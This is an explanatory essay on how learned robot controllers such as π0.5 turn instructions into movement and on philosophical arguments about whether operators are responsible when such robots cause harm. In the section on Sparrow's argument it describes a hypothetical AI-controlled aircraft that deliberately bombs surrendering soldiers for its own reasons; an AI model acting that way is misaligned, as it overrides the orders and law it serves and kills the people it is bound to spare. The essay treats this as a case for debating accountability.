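# Black-Box Robot Controllers and the Accountability of the People Who Command Them

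## How a learned robot controller turns an instruction into movement

A learned robot controller, which roboticists also call a policy, is a neural network that takes in a robot's sensor readings and outputs its next action. Engineers train the network on recorded examples, or by trial and error, until its outputs come close to the movements they want, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The newest controllers accept instructions in ordinary language, so a person with no knowledge of robotics can tell a robot to clear the table and then leave the room. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far that person, the operator, should be held responsible if the robot throws away a passport along with the napkins. Those who would excuse the operator usually argue that operators cannot foresee what such robots do, and that without foresight there is no responsibility.

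### Programmed robots and learned controllers

A traditional industrial arm follows a program. A technician enters a series of positions, software computes the joint angles that bring the gripper to each one, and a motor controller at every joint moves it to its target angle. The most common motor controller, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, pushes a joint harder the further it is from its target and damps the push according to the joint's speed. Each step has an equation that an engineer can inspect. If the arm hits a shelf, the engineer can trace the collision to its cause, such as a mistyped position or a moved shelf.

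Robots that follow hand-written rules are inflexible. Most robots still run through "narrow, repetitive task sequences", according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its current robot models. In an account published by the US start-up Physical Intelligence, a customer that packs online orders with robots blames the long failure to automate this work on the variety of items, packaging that bends, and the other machinery around the robot. These produce more cases than anyone could write rules for.

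A learned controller works out a robot's movements from its training, so nobody has to type in each position. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a controller of the same name, trained on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web. The finished system cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that it had no recordings of. When a robot of this kind hits a shelf, nobody can trace the collision to a mistyped position, because the controller computes its movements from a few billion numbers adjusted during training.

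### One instruction, step by step

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA: a learned controller that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Suppose the operator says "put the soup in the basket", a task that comes back in the experiments that look inside such controllers.

The images, the words and the current positions of the robot's joints go into a vision-language backbone, a network that other engineers had already trained on pictures and text from the web. The backbone has about 3 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026). It converts its inputs into long lists of numbers. If training has gone well, those lists encode the can's position and its connection with the word "soup", though no single entry is labeled with either.

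π0.5 then produces a short piece of text, a subtask such as "pick up the soup can". In the design that Black and colleagues describe, the movements depend on this subtask and on the images, and no longer on the operator's own sentence. The operator's words therefore reach the arm only through a paraphrase that the network generated. Anyone watching a screen can read the paraphrase, which gives some notice of what the robot is about to attempt, though none of how it will go about it.

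A smaller network of about 300 million parameters, called the action module or "action expert", produces the movements in chunks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant et al., 2026) describes a version of π0.5 whose chunks each contain 50 successive actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The two-armed mobile robots in the household tests need 18 or 19 numbers per action.

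To fill a chunk, the module uses a method called flow matching. It starts from a chunk of random numbers and shifts them, in small steps, towards a plausible movement. In training, engineers take a chunk $x_1$ that a robot actually performed in a recording and a chunk $x_0$ of pure noise, and blend the two in some proportion $t$, where 0 is all noise and 1 is all movement. They show the network the blend and adjust it until its output is close to $x_1 - x_0$, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. In use there is no recorded movement to aim at, so the system follows the direction that the network predicts:

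$$x_{t+0.1} = x_t + 0.1\, v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current chunk, $o$ is what the backbone has extracted from images and words, and $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction. The controller takes ten such steps to turn noise into movement. For example, if one number in the chunk, on a scale from −1 to 1, starts as noise at 0.8 and the movement requires 0.2, the direction is −0.6, and ten steps of −0.06 bring the number to 0.2.

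In practice, the recordings rarely show only one right movement. If some of the people who made them gripped cans from the left and others from the right, both grips are plausible, and the random starting numbers determine which one the robot uses. The controller produces the same chunk of movement from the same images, words and starting numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, but different starting numbers can produce a different chunk.

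The robot then carries out part of the chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle starts again. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that most robots running the predecessor model took 50 actions a second and computed a new chunk after every 25. During that half second, new images cannot alter the movement. If the can rolls away, the arm keeps reaching for where it stood. At this rate, a five-minute chore takes 600 chunks, each beginning from new noise and from a scene that the earlier chunks have rearranged.

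The lowest layer of π0.5 is still classical, with simple PD controllers that move the joints to the targets the network outputs. An engineer can inspect these controllers completely and learn almost nothing about why the robot reached for the tomatoes, because the network sets the targets. In the tests by Black and colleagues, no separate software planned the path or checked it for collisions.

### The controllers of late 2026

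Several companies now offer generalist controllers, single networks that handle many tasks and often many robot bodies. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. It moves a humanoid's entire body, whereas previous versions moved only the upper body. A companion model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles the conversation with the user, breaks the job into steps and coordinates with the VLA to carry them out, so here too the operator's instruction is turned into a machine-made plan before the arm moves. Parada says ER 2 can also stop the robot when a person comes too close. Developers can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio, but only early-access partners can use the VLA.

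Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. The company says in its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), that the model can follow new commands and perform tasks that were not in its training data. The model has a backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action module of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Since 13 October, Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models through a beta cloud service that lets customers train them further on their own recordings. The Californian company Figure builds its humanoid, Figure 03, around its own VLA, Helix. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 also generates movements by flow matching. On 5 August, Xiaomi released its model for anyone to use, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

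### Opacity, unpredictability and unreliability

People who complain about "black-box" robots often confuse three properties, each of which can occur without the other two. A controller is opaque if people cannot explain why it produced a given movement. It is unpredictable if they cannot tell beforehand what it will do, and unreliable if it often fails at its task.

A machine can be unpredictable, unreliable or opaque without being either of the other two. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner that drives straight until it bumps into something and then turns through a random angle is merely unpredictable. Nobody can say where it will be in ten minutes, but its owner could read the whole program in a minute, and the floor is clean after an hour. A programmed arm that closes its gripper at a fixed point, beside a conveyor whose boxes now arrive ten centimetres too far to the left, is merely unreliable.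 Everyone on the factory floor knows that it will miss the next box, and why. A network that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones under constant lighting and hardly ever errs is merely opaque. The staff can tell what it will do with the next tomato, but not which features of the image determine the result.

VLAs have all three properties to some degree, for different reasons. Wulff and Cangelosi call the mechanisms behind VLAs' behaviour "largely a black box". These mechanisms are hard to understand even when the model's parameters are public. Physical Intelligence published all of π0's parameters in February 2025, but reading those numbers does not explain the robot's movement. Interpretability research tries to make networks easier to understand by finding out what they represent inside and which parts of them cause their behaviour.

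The robot's movements are also unpredictable because they depend on images its cameras haven't recorded yet. Someone with a copy of π0, the current images and the starting noise could compute the next chunk in less than a tenth of a second, without understanding any of it. They couldn't do the same for a chunk a minute later, because the can may have slipped a little in the gripper by then and they don't have the images that would show it. A VLA doesn't have to start from noise. In *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), each chunk starts from the robot's own recent actions instead of random numbers. This removes one source of variation but leaves the network as opaque as before.

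### Two kinds of forecast

"Nobody can predict what it will do" can mean two things, because there are two kinds of forecast. A single-run forecast is a prediction of what the robot will do on one occasion, such as whether the soup will end up in the basket tonight. A failure-rate forecast is a prediction of how often the robot will fail over many occasions of a given kind. The second can be possible when the first is not. For example, a casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it can predict its margin over a year very accurately.

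Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Figure tested its latest controller, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes around San Francisco where it had collected no training data. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels, and completed 56% of the tasks in full. A version without the new pretraining completed 8%. A buyer in a similar home can therefore expect a little under half of such tasks to go unfinished or wrong. This rate is almost no help in predicting whether a task will succeed on a particular evening, since someone who always predicted success would be wrong 44% of the time.

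A failure rate also depends on what the testers count. Figure counted an attempt as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Black and colleagues scored π0.5 roughly by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. Neither score distinguishes a towel left in a heap from a towel dropped on a hot stove, which is the distinction that matters for responsibility. Testers can estimate failure rates for narrower conditions, such as heavy cans or poorly lit kitchens, by collecting more rollouts (complete attempts at a task) under those conditions. The narrower the conditions, the more informative a failure-rate forecast is about the case at hand.

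### The operator and the senses of responsibility

The operator is the person who gives a robot its instruction or sets it running, such as a household user, a supervising driver or a military commander. The maker designs and trains the controller or builds the machine, and the owner has legal title to the robot. One person may hold more than one of these roles, but different people often hold them. The robotics company 1X sells its home robot NEO for $20,000 and also offers it for $499 a month, so the user may not be the owner. A visiting grandmother who asks the robot to fetch her tea is its operator for that errand, even though she has never seen the contract. A firm that further trains a model on its own recordings does part of the maker's work.

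"Responsible" has several senses as well. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, list among others role responsibility (the duties that come with a position), causal responsibility (a person's actual influence on the outcome), moral responsibility and liability. For the operator of a robot, three consequences need separate names:

- **Blame** means deserving reproach. A driver who reads messages at the wheel and hits a cyclist deserves it.
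- **Answerability** means owing an explanation. A teacher who loses a pupil on a school trip owes the parents an account of what happened, even if she did everything right.
- **Liability** means owing compensation or punishment under the law. In many places a dog's owner must pay for a bite although the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner had no reason to expect it.

The examples of the teacher and the dog's owner show that a person can owe an explanation or money without being to blame. Operators may therefore still have these obligations even if an argument clears them of blame.

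Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blame. Under the knowledge condition, a person deserves blame only for what they foresaw or should have foreseen. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest with a nut allergy is not to blame if the guest never mentioned the allergy, but is to blame if the guest wrote it on a reply card that the host did not read. Under the control condition, a person deserves blame only for what they had enough control over. A bus passenger who sees that the driver is about to run a red light is not to blame for the crash.

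What someone "should have foreseen" is open to interpretation. Douer and Meyer open with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk system. The chief executive resigned. They suggest it is less clear than it looks whether he should have had to, because many warning systems raise so many false alarms that staff learn to discount them.

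Douer and Meyer also treat repeated use of a system differently from a single event. For repeated use, they measure the human share of responsibility by how much uncertainty about the outcomes remains once the machine's inputs, analysis and chosen actions are known. If none remains, the human share is zero. A single accident does not provide the statistics this calculation needs, so they ask, among other things, how reasonable the person's action was given the information available at the time. Where the machine alone determined the action, as when a car brakes by itself in an emergency, they put the human contribution at zero. Applied to a VLA, this would give the operator no share of responsibility for how the gripper closed. The operator would still have decided to give that instruction in that room, and that decision could be judged by what the operator knew.

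An operator will usually know how often a robot fails, but not whether it will fail on a particular run. Suppose a father has read that a robot drops one load in fifty, and he sends it past his toddler with a pan of hot soup. He has a good failure-rate forecast but no single-run forecast. If the robot spills the soup and scalds the child, and the knowledge condition requires a single-run forecast, the father escapes blame. Unless someone else is to blame, the case becomes a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has done harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible for it.

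## The argument that nobody can be blamed for what a learning machine does

The debate about responsibility gaps began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its operator nor its maker can predict what it will do, so nobody can fairly blame either of them for the harm it causes. Later philosophers have extended his argument to weapons and medicine, while others have replied that the operator remains responsible.

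### Matthias's argument and his robots

Matthias starts with machines that don't learn. The manual of such a machine describes what it does in normal use, and in his account this is how control passes from the maker to the operator. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for whatever it does within that description. If it does something else, it has a flaw, and the responsibility goes back to the maker. The manual can be unwritten. Everybody knows what candles do, so a man who burns down his house with one is fully responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The argument then runs as follows:

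1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Operators control a machine because the manual specifies what it will do.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so no manual can specify what it will do.
4. Its operator therefore cannot predict its behaviour and does not have enough control over it.
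5. Its maker cannot predict its behaviour either, because this depends on what the machine encounters after it leaves the factory.
6. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what the machine does.

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he concludes that the operator and the maker escape liability as well as blame. The conclusion about liability needs a separate argument, because people can be liable without being to blame, as a dog's owner can be for a first bite.

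Matthias's first robot is a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for an accident like this and that society bears the loss. He then supposes that the vehicle can learn. Whenever it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It uses these records to avoid difficult terrain, but it falls into a hole again. Matthias does not blame the technician, who gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on pictures it had collected on Mars, which were not part of the original program.

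Adaptive lifts were already in use in 2004. Such a lift learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. During a week-long conference on one floor, it can keep idle cars waiting there, but it must stop doing so afterwards. In Matthias's example, the lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the minimum overall, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias adds that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

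Matthias's example closest to a household robot is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony had been selling since 1999. He imagines an advanced version that alters its own gait and discovers that galloping saves battery power. It gallops around the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody is responsible, but he does not answer directly. His argument is weaker here than in his Mars example because, although the parents could not have foreseen the gallop, anyone who lets a robot run around near a small child can foresee a collision.

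Matthias also claims that neural networks are black boxes "owing to the principles of their architecture". A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, whereas older expert systems used written rules that an engineer could read and correct. People can give a network test inputs and observe the outputs, but they cannot see what information it contains or, more importantly for Matthias, what information is missing. He compares this to our inability to look into other people's heads, which is why we set examinations. But an employer still deserves blame for giving a van to someone who failed the driving test, even though the employer can't look into the driver's head either.

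The training process can be opaque too. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a finished network's predictions from "learning opacity", the difficulty of understanding how training produced the network. Even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how the network learns. But opacity alone doesn't establish Matthias's conclusion. His argument is about people who don't know what a machine will do, and the staff who use an opaque but reliable tomato sorter do know.

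### Robots that no longer learn

Matthias's rover, lift and robot dog learn while they work, but most current robot controllers do not. VLAs are "usually deployed frozen", according to *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), meaning that their parameters stay as training left them. A frozen robot cannot learn a new behavior, such as galloping, in somebody's apartment. It surprises people because it meets a kitchen unlike those in its training data, or because the random numbers behind its movements come out differently. Chance alone can change the result. When the researchers ran a VLA three times from each seed (a number that fixes how a trial is set up), 39–60% of the seeds produced both successes and failures.

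Freezing a network removes one of Matthias's reasons for thinking that nobody can predict a learning machine. He says that people cannot fully check a network that learns in use, even by testing it, because its contents keep changing. Tests of a frozen network remain valid as long as conditions resemble those of the tests. The maker can run it a thousand times and print failure-rate forecasts in the manual, similar to the one that Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes produced.

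Matthias anticipated this answer and rejected it in a footnote. He grants that people can predict learning machines statistically. But he argues that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this does not rule out errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. For frozen robots, the argument depends on this footnote. If blame requires a forecast of what the robot will do on a particular run, the argument holds, because neither the operator nor the maker has one. But if a forecast of the failure rate can be enough, the argument fails for an operator who has read the test results, because she knows what risk she is taking.

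The candle example is a problem for the footnote. The man who burned down his house knew only that candles sometimes start fires, not that his would do so that night, yet Matthias holds him fully responsible. In another of Matthias's examples, a trained network looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist, and its designers have designed it to err towards false alarms rather than missed cancers. Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms if the limitations of the machine "are clearly known beforehand", and adds that society as a whole has decided to accept the risk. Here too, knowledge of a machine's weaknesses helps to settle who is responsible for its errors.

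Matthias could answer that the owner of a candle knows what kinds of thing candles do, while the owner of a household robot may know how often it fails without knowing what kinds of failure to expect. A robot told to clear the table might break a glass, throw away a passport or put a towel on a hot stove, and nobody has a complete list of the possibilities. This part of the argument still applies when the controller is frozen, because a robot in a new situation can do things that no tester has seen. But it excuses fewer people than Matthias thought, because it doesn't cover kinds of failure that testers have already found.

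*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reduces Matthias's argument to two premises: learning systems are very difficult to control and predict, and people are responsible for a system's actions only if they can "sufficiently" control and predict it. The word "sufficiently" leaves open what kind of prediction a person must be able to make. Lang and his co-authors also hold that ignorance excuses a person only if it is not their own fault. An operator who never opened the manual is not excused for not knowing the failure rates printed in it.

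Learning during use is also coming back. Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *Learning while Deploying* (2026) that fixed training data cannot cover the new objects, tasks and rare failures that robots meet in use. They had 16 two-armed robots restock groceries and make tea and cocktails while a central system kept updating their shared controller, which reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar system with up to 96 robots, in which staff only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The robots' success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

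Even a robot with frozen parameters can change its behaviour. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language-action models a memory of their previous attempts and the rewards that followed. The parameters stay fixed during use, but the contents of the memory affect the next movement. On simulated tasks seen in training, the average success rate was 66.2%, against 48.6% for π0.5 without the memory.

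Fleet learning makes one of Matthias's problems worse and another better. An operator's robot may behave differently today because of what happened to other robots yesterday, so she can't keep up with the changes by watching her own machine. But the updates come from a central system, and whoever runs it can test a new version before sending it out. This gives the maker back some of the control that Matthias thought it had lost. Learning can also make failures rarer, as it did in phone packaging.

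### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) describes an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion about the orders. The machine bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

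He considers the programmers first. If the makers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who sent it into battle anyway. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Negligent programmers are still to blame, but blaming the others would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

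The operator in this example is the commanding officer. Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" only means that people cannot always predict what the weapon will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, but the officer accepts this risk when giving the order and remains responsible for the deaths. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. He admits that it remains somewhat mysterious what it means to say that such a machine "could" attack the wrong target.

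The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. To hold someone responsible is to treat them as a proper object of punishment, and in Sparrow's view only something that can suffer can be punished. The suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them, but who cannot bear full responsibility themselves. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, so unpredictability is not the whole difficulty.

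Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons in war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He considers this a condition of just war because we owe it to our enemies, and to their grieving relatives, that someone answers for the decision to kill. An army that deploys them anyway is unfair either to the victims, if it holds nobody responsible, or to the officer, if it punishes him for something he did not control. Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects people to be removed from these decisions because combat is fast and radio links are vulnerable. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must adapt its morals and laws to them. States have since debated rules for such weapons.

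Sparrow's argument is much less useful than Matthias's for excusing the operator of a household robot. A VLA that knocks over a vase because its random starting numbers came out badly is unpredictable in the same way as artillery. To excuse the operator on Sparrow's grounds, one would have to show that the robot acted for its own ends, and neither a frozen network nor a random starting number is evidence of that. Sparrow himself considered the autonomous weapons of 2007 still comparable to other long-range weapons.

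### Four gaps and their causes

Matthias and Sparrow both ask mainly whom we can blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this is only one of four problems. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain to one another what they did and why. Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a public forum, such as a parliament or a court. Active responsibility is the duty to ensure in advance that a system does no harm. The table applies their account of the causes of these gaps to robots.

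| Gap | Role of unpredictability | Role of opacity | Other causes | Example with a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Main technical cause: people cannot foresee or prevent the harm | Contributes, by making the harm harder to foresee | Many people each contribute a little | A delivery robot swerves into a cyclist, and neither its user nor its maker could have expected it |
| Moral accountability | Minor | Main technical cause | Trade secrets, long chains of decisions | A nurse cannot tell a patient why the robot took away his tray |
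| Public accountability | Minor | Contributes | Outsourcing to private firms, software staff whose work the public does not see | A city cannot explain why its patrol robot stopped one man and not another |
| Active responsibility | None directly | None directly | Poor training, lack of awareness, pressure from superiors | A warehouse manager never asks how the robot behaves near visitors |

Better forecasts would therefore help mainly with assigning blame, and better interpretability mainly with giving explanations. If a robot vacuum cleaner that turns through random angles breaks a vase, there may be nobody to blame, but its owner can explain exactly how the accident happened. The staff running an opaque tomato sorter may be open to blame because they can foresee that it will reject a certain tomato, yet still be unable to tell the farmer why.

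Lang and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI that classifies it as benign, and the patient dies. The radiologist faces an "anticipatory gap" because he knows the system's margin of error but can't predict when, where or for whom the errors will occur. This is the gap between a failure-rate forecast and a single-run forecast. He also faces an "explanatory gap", which limits what he can tell the family about how or why the AI went wrong. Lang and colleagues don't think the anticipatory gap clears him completely, since he keeps any responsibility that lies outside the two gaps.

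Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that responsibility gaps are older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies produce them whenever a harm results from many small contributions, none of which is blameworthy in itself. Responsibility is easier to trace when a household user gives one robot one instruction, though the robot's maker and the suppliers of its software and training data also contribute to what it does. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing to replace it with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

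### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. They model groups of people and machines that influence one another, and divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They require four things of any legitimate division:

- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
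- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops, in which a machine influences a person who in turn influences the machine. Let $\Lambda$ be the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in the loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate it by multiplying how often the machine acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They argue that no member of the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above $1-\Lambda$. With $n$ members, the shares then add up to at most $n(1-\Lambda)$, which is less than 1 whenever

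$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Above this threshold, the "accountability horizon", no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. For one operator and one robot, $n$ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the robot's autonomy is 0.6, each of them can carry at most 0.4, so 0.2 of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The model is a poor fit for a father and his robot. If he sends it off with hot soup and leaves the room, he is not in a loop with it, so the theorem does not apply to him. It might apply if he stayed to watch and correct the robot, but careful supervision is hardly a reason to excuse him. The theorem also assumes that a machine's behaviour is a blend of a part that follows human wishes and an autonomous part. Tibebu and Shemtaga admit that this is less natural for networks trained end to end, as VLAs largely are, and offer a weaker condition for them. They checked that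 the mathematics is consistent on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but did not test it on real robots.

In this model, the robot can also carry a share of the responsibility, an idea Sparrow would reject. If only the operator can be responsible, completeness requires her share to be 1, and the foreseeability bound allows this only if she was certain of the outcome beforehand.

The foreseeability bound is implausible even without a robot. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. He knows the chance of killing the stranger is one in six, so the bound limits his responsibility for the death to one sixth, even though nobody else is responsible. Similarly, the father who knows his robot drops one load in fifty would bear at most 2% of the responsibility for the child's scalds. The axiom assumes what Matthias asserted in his footnote, that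 knowing the odds of a harm is not enough to make a person fully responsible for it.

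## Arguments that the operator remains responsible, wholly or in part

Philosophers who reply to Matthias and Sparrow mostly grant that an operator cannot predict what a learning machine will do on a particular occasion, but they deny that this settles who is responsible. Some blame the operator for taking the risk. Others think she owes the victim an answer or an apology even though she is not to blame. Still others blame makers and regulators. One philosopher welcomes some of the responsibility gaps.

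### Starting a machine you know you cannot predict

The simplest reply to Matthias is that an operator who knows her robot sometimes does harm is like a man who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger. Both knowingly take a risk of harming someone, although the operator is usually much less likely to do harm and usually has better reasons for taking the risk.

The risk adds up with use. Suppose that a household robot causes a harmful surprise, such as a scald or a broken heirloom, once in 200 instructions on average, and that every instruction carries the same risk independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful surprise in $n$ instructions is then

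$$1 - 0.995^{n}$$

The chance of at least one harmful surprise is 0.5% for a single instruction, passes 50% at the 139th, and reaches about 87% at the 400th. A family that gives the robot five instructions a day reaches the 400th in 80 days and should expect about two harmful surprises by then. For any one instruction, "nothing will go wrong" is still the best forecast, and it is right 199 times out of 200. The family can foresee that harm will probably happen, but not when.

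The 87% figure holds only if the risk is the same everywhere. If half of all homes have a harmful surprise in 1 in 100 instructions and the other half never have one, the average is still 1 in 200, but only about 49% of homes will have had a harmful surprise after 400 instructions. An operator needs the rate for homes and tasks like her own to know what risk she is taking.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich applies similar reasoning to the control condition. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) reports his argument that a military commander who has no control over a particular harm by an autonomous weapon still controls the risk of that harm, and that others can therefore fairly hold the commander responsible.

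But the knowledge condition may require more than a vague forecast that "something harmful will happen." In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) counts harms within a system's known error rate as foreseen, even if nobody wanted them, and harms outside the calculated risks as unforeseen. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots to help residents out of their chairs. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

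By this standard, a rate of 1 in 200 covers spilled soup if the testers counted spills, but not a kind of harm that never occurred in the tests. The reply that the operator knowingly took a risk therefore works for familiar failures but does not account for Tom's injury.

An operator may also have been given the wrong rate of harmful surprises. Suppose the manual gives the rate as 1 in 20,000 instructions, although the maker's own tests showed 1 in 200. At the printed rate, 400 instructions carry a 2% chance of a harmful surprise, so the operator did not knowingly accept the actual risk. Porter sets such cases aside by assuming that no maker has foreseen the harm and hidden it from the user, which she admits may be optimistic. Under the knowledge condition, the maker who misled the operator is to blame, and the operator is not, as long as she had no reason to doubt the manual. She loses that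 excuse if she sees two harmful surprises in the first 50 instructions. At the printed rate, that would happen about three times in a million, so she should then stop trusting the manual.

### Delegation and the start button

For harms that nobody measured, Porter relies on the idea of delegation. An operator who sends a robot to do a job hands over decisions that a person would otherwise have made, unlike someone running a washing machine, who chooses the temperature and spin cycle while the machine does what its makers specified. Because the operator starts the task and authorises the robot to take a person's place, Porter concludes that the harm is as attributable to her as if she had acted personally, whether or not she foresaw it. The reasoning resembles the usual treatment of drunk drivers, who cannot plead loss of control because they chose to drink and then to drive.

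"Attributable" here means that others may ask the operator to justify her decision and may judge her by her answer. Whether she also deserves blame is a separate question. The regulators who approved the robot and the engineers who set its limits are in the same position, because they also took part in the decision to delegate. Porter would use the details of each case to determine how much responsibility each of them bears. This account fits the deceived operator badly, because the actual risk was not the one she authorised.

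One can object that Porter assumes what she needs to prove. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting does not usually become responsible for everything the assistant does while arranging it, and Porter agrees that human delegates can share the responsibility or act outside their mandate. She answers that today's machines cannot share responsibility because they are not moral agents.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, rejects the word "delegation" but still holds the operator responsible. A delegate can accept or refuse a task, whereas a program can only run after somebody activates it. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. If everything goes to plan, he holds that person responsible for the cars. In a second scenario, a part is missing and the robots improvise a replacement from other parts, so the cars differ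 from the design. Calderonio argues that the robots, however inventive, are still executing a program that a human started, unlike a person woken by an alarm clock, who can stay in bed.

Calderonio argues that Sparrow's commander meets the control condition by choosing to activate the weapon, and that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may make mistakes. But he concedes that holding the person who pressed the button entirely responsible in the second factory scenario "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did.

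Calderonio's concession shows why his argument is weak. Pressing the button was necessary for the harm, but so was building the factory and connecting it to the electricity supply, and nobody blames the people who did that. The commander is different because he could foresee mistakes, so Calderonio's argument depends on the same foresight as the reply that the operator knowingly took a risk. The last human decision also becomes weaker evidence of responsibility as instructions get broader. If a user tells a robot in January to keep the kitchen tidy and it breaks something in June, her instruction is still the last human decision, but it is little evidence of what she knew or could have prevented in June.

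### Tolerable failure rates

Knowing that an action might cause harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy, or every motorist would deserve blame after every accident. A man who pulls the trigger of a revolver aimed at a stranger, with one of its six chambers loaded at random, deserves blame if the stranger dies because nothing justified the risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, ask which risks are justified, and base their account for autonomous weapons on ordinary engineering.

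Their central concept is the tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. Setting it means weighing the cost of building the system against its value, the expected cost of its failures and the question of who bears that cost. A bridge might have to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to +50°C, under vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses, there are several possible culprits:

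- If someone drove a 7-ton truck across it, the driver is responsible.
- If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too.
- If the engineer met a legal standard that was laxer than morality requires, and had no reason to know this, the responsibility is public.
- If the river rose to a level expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

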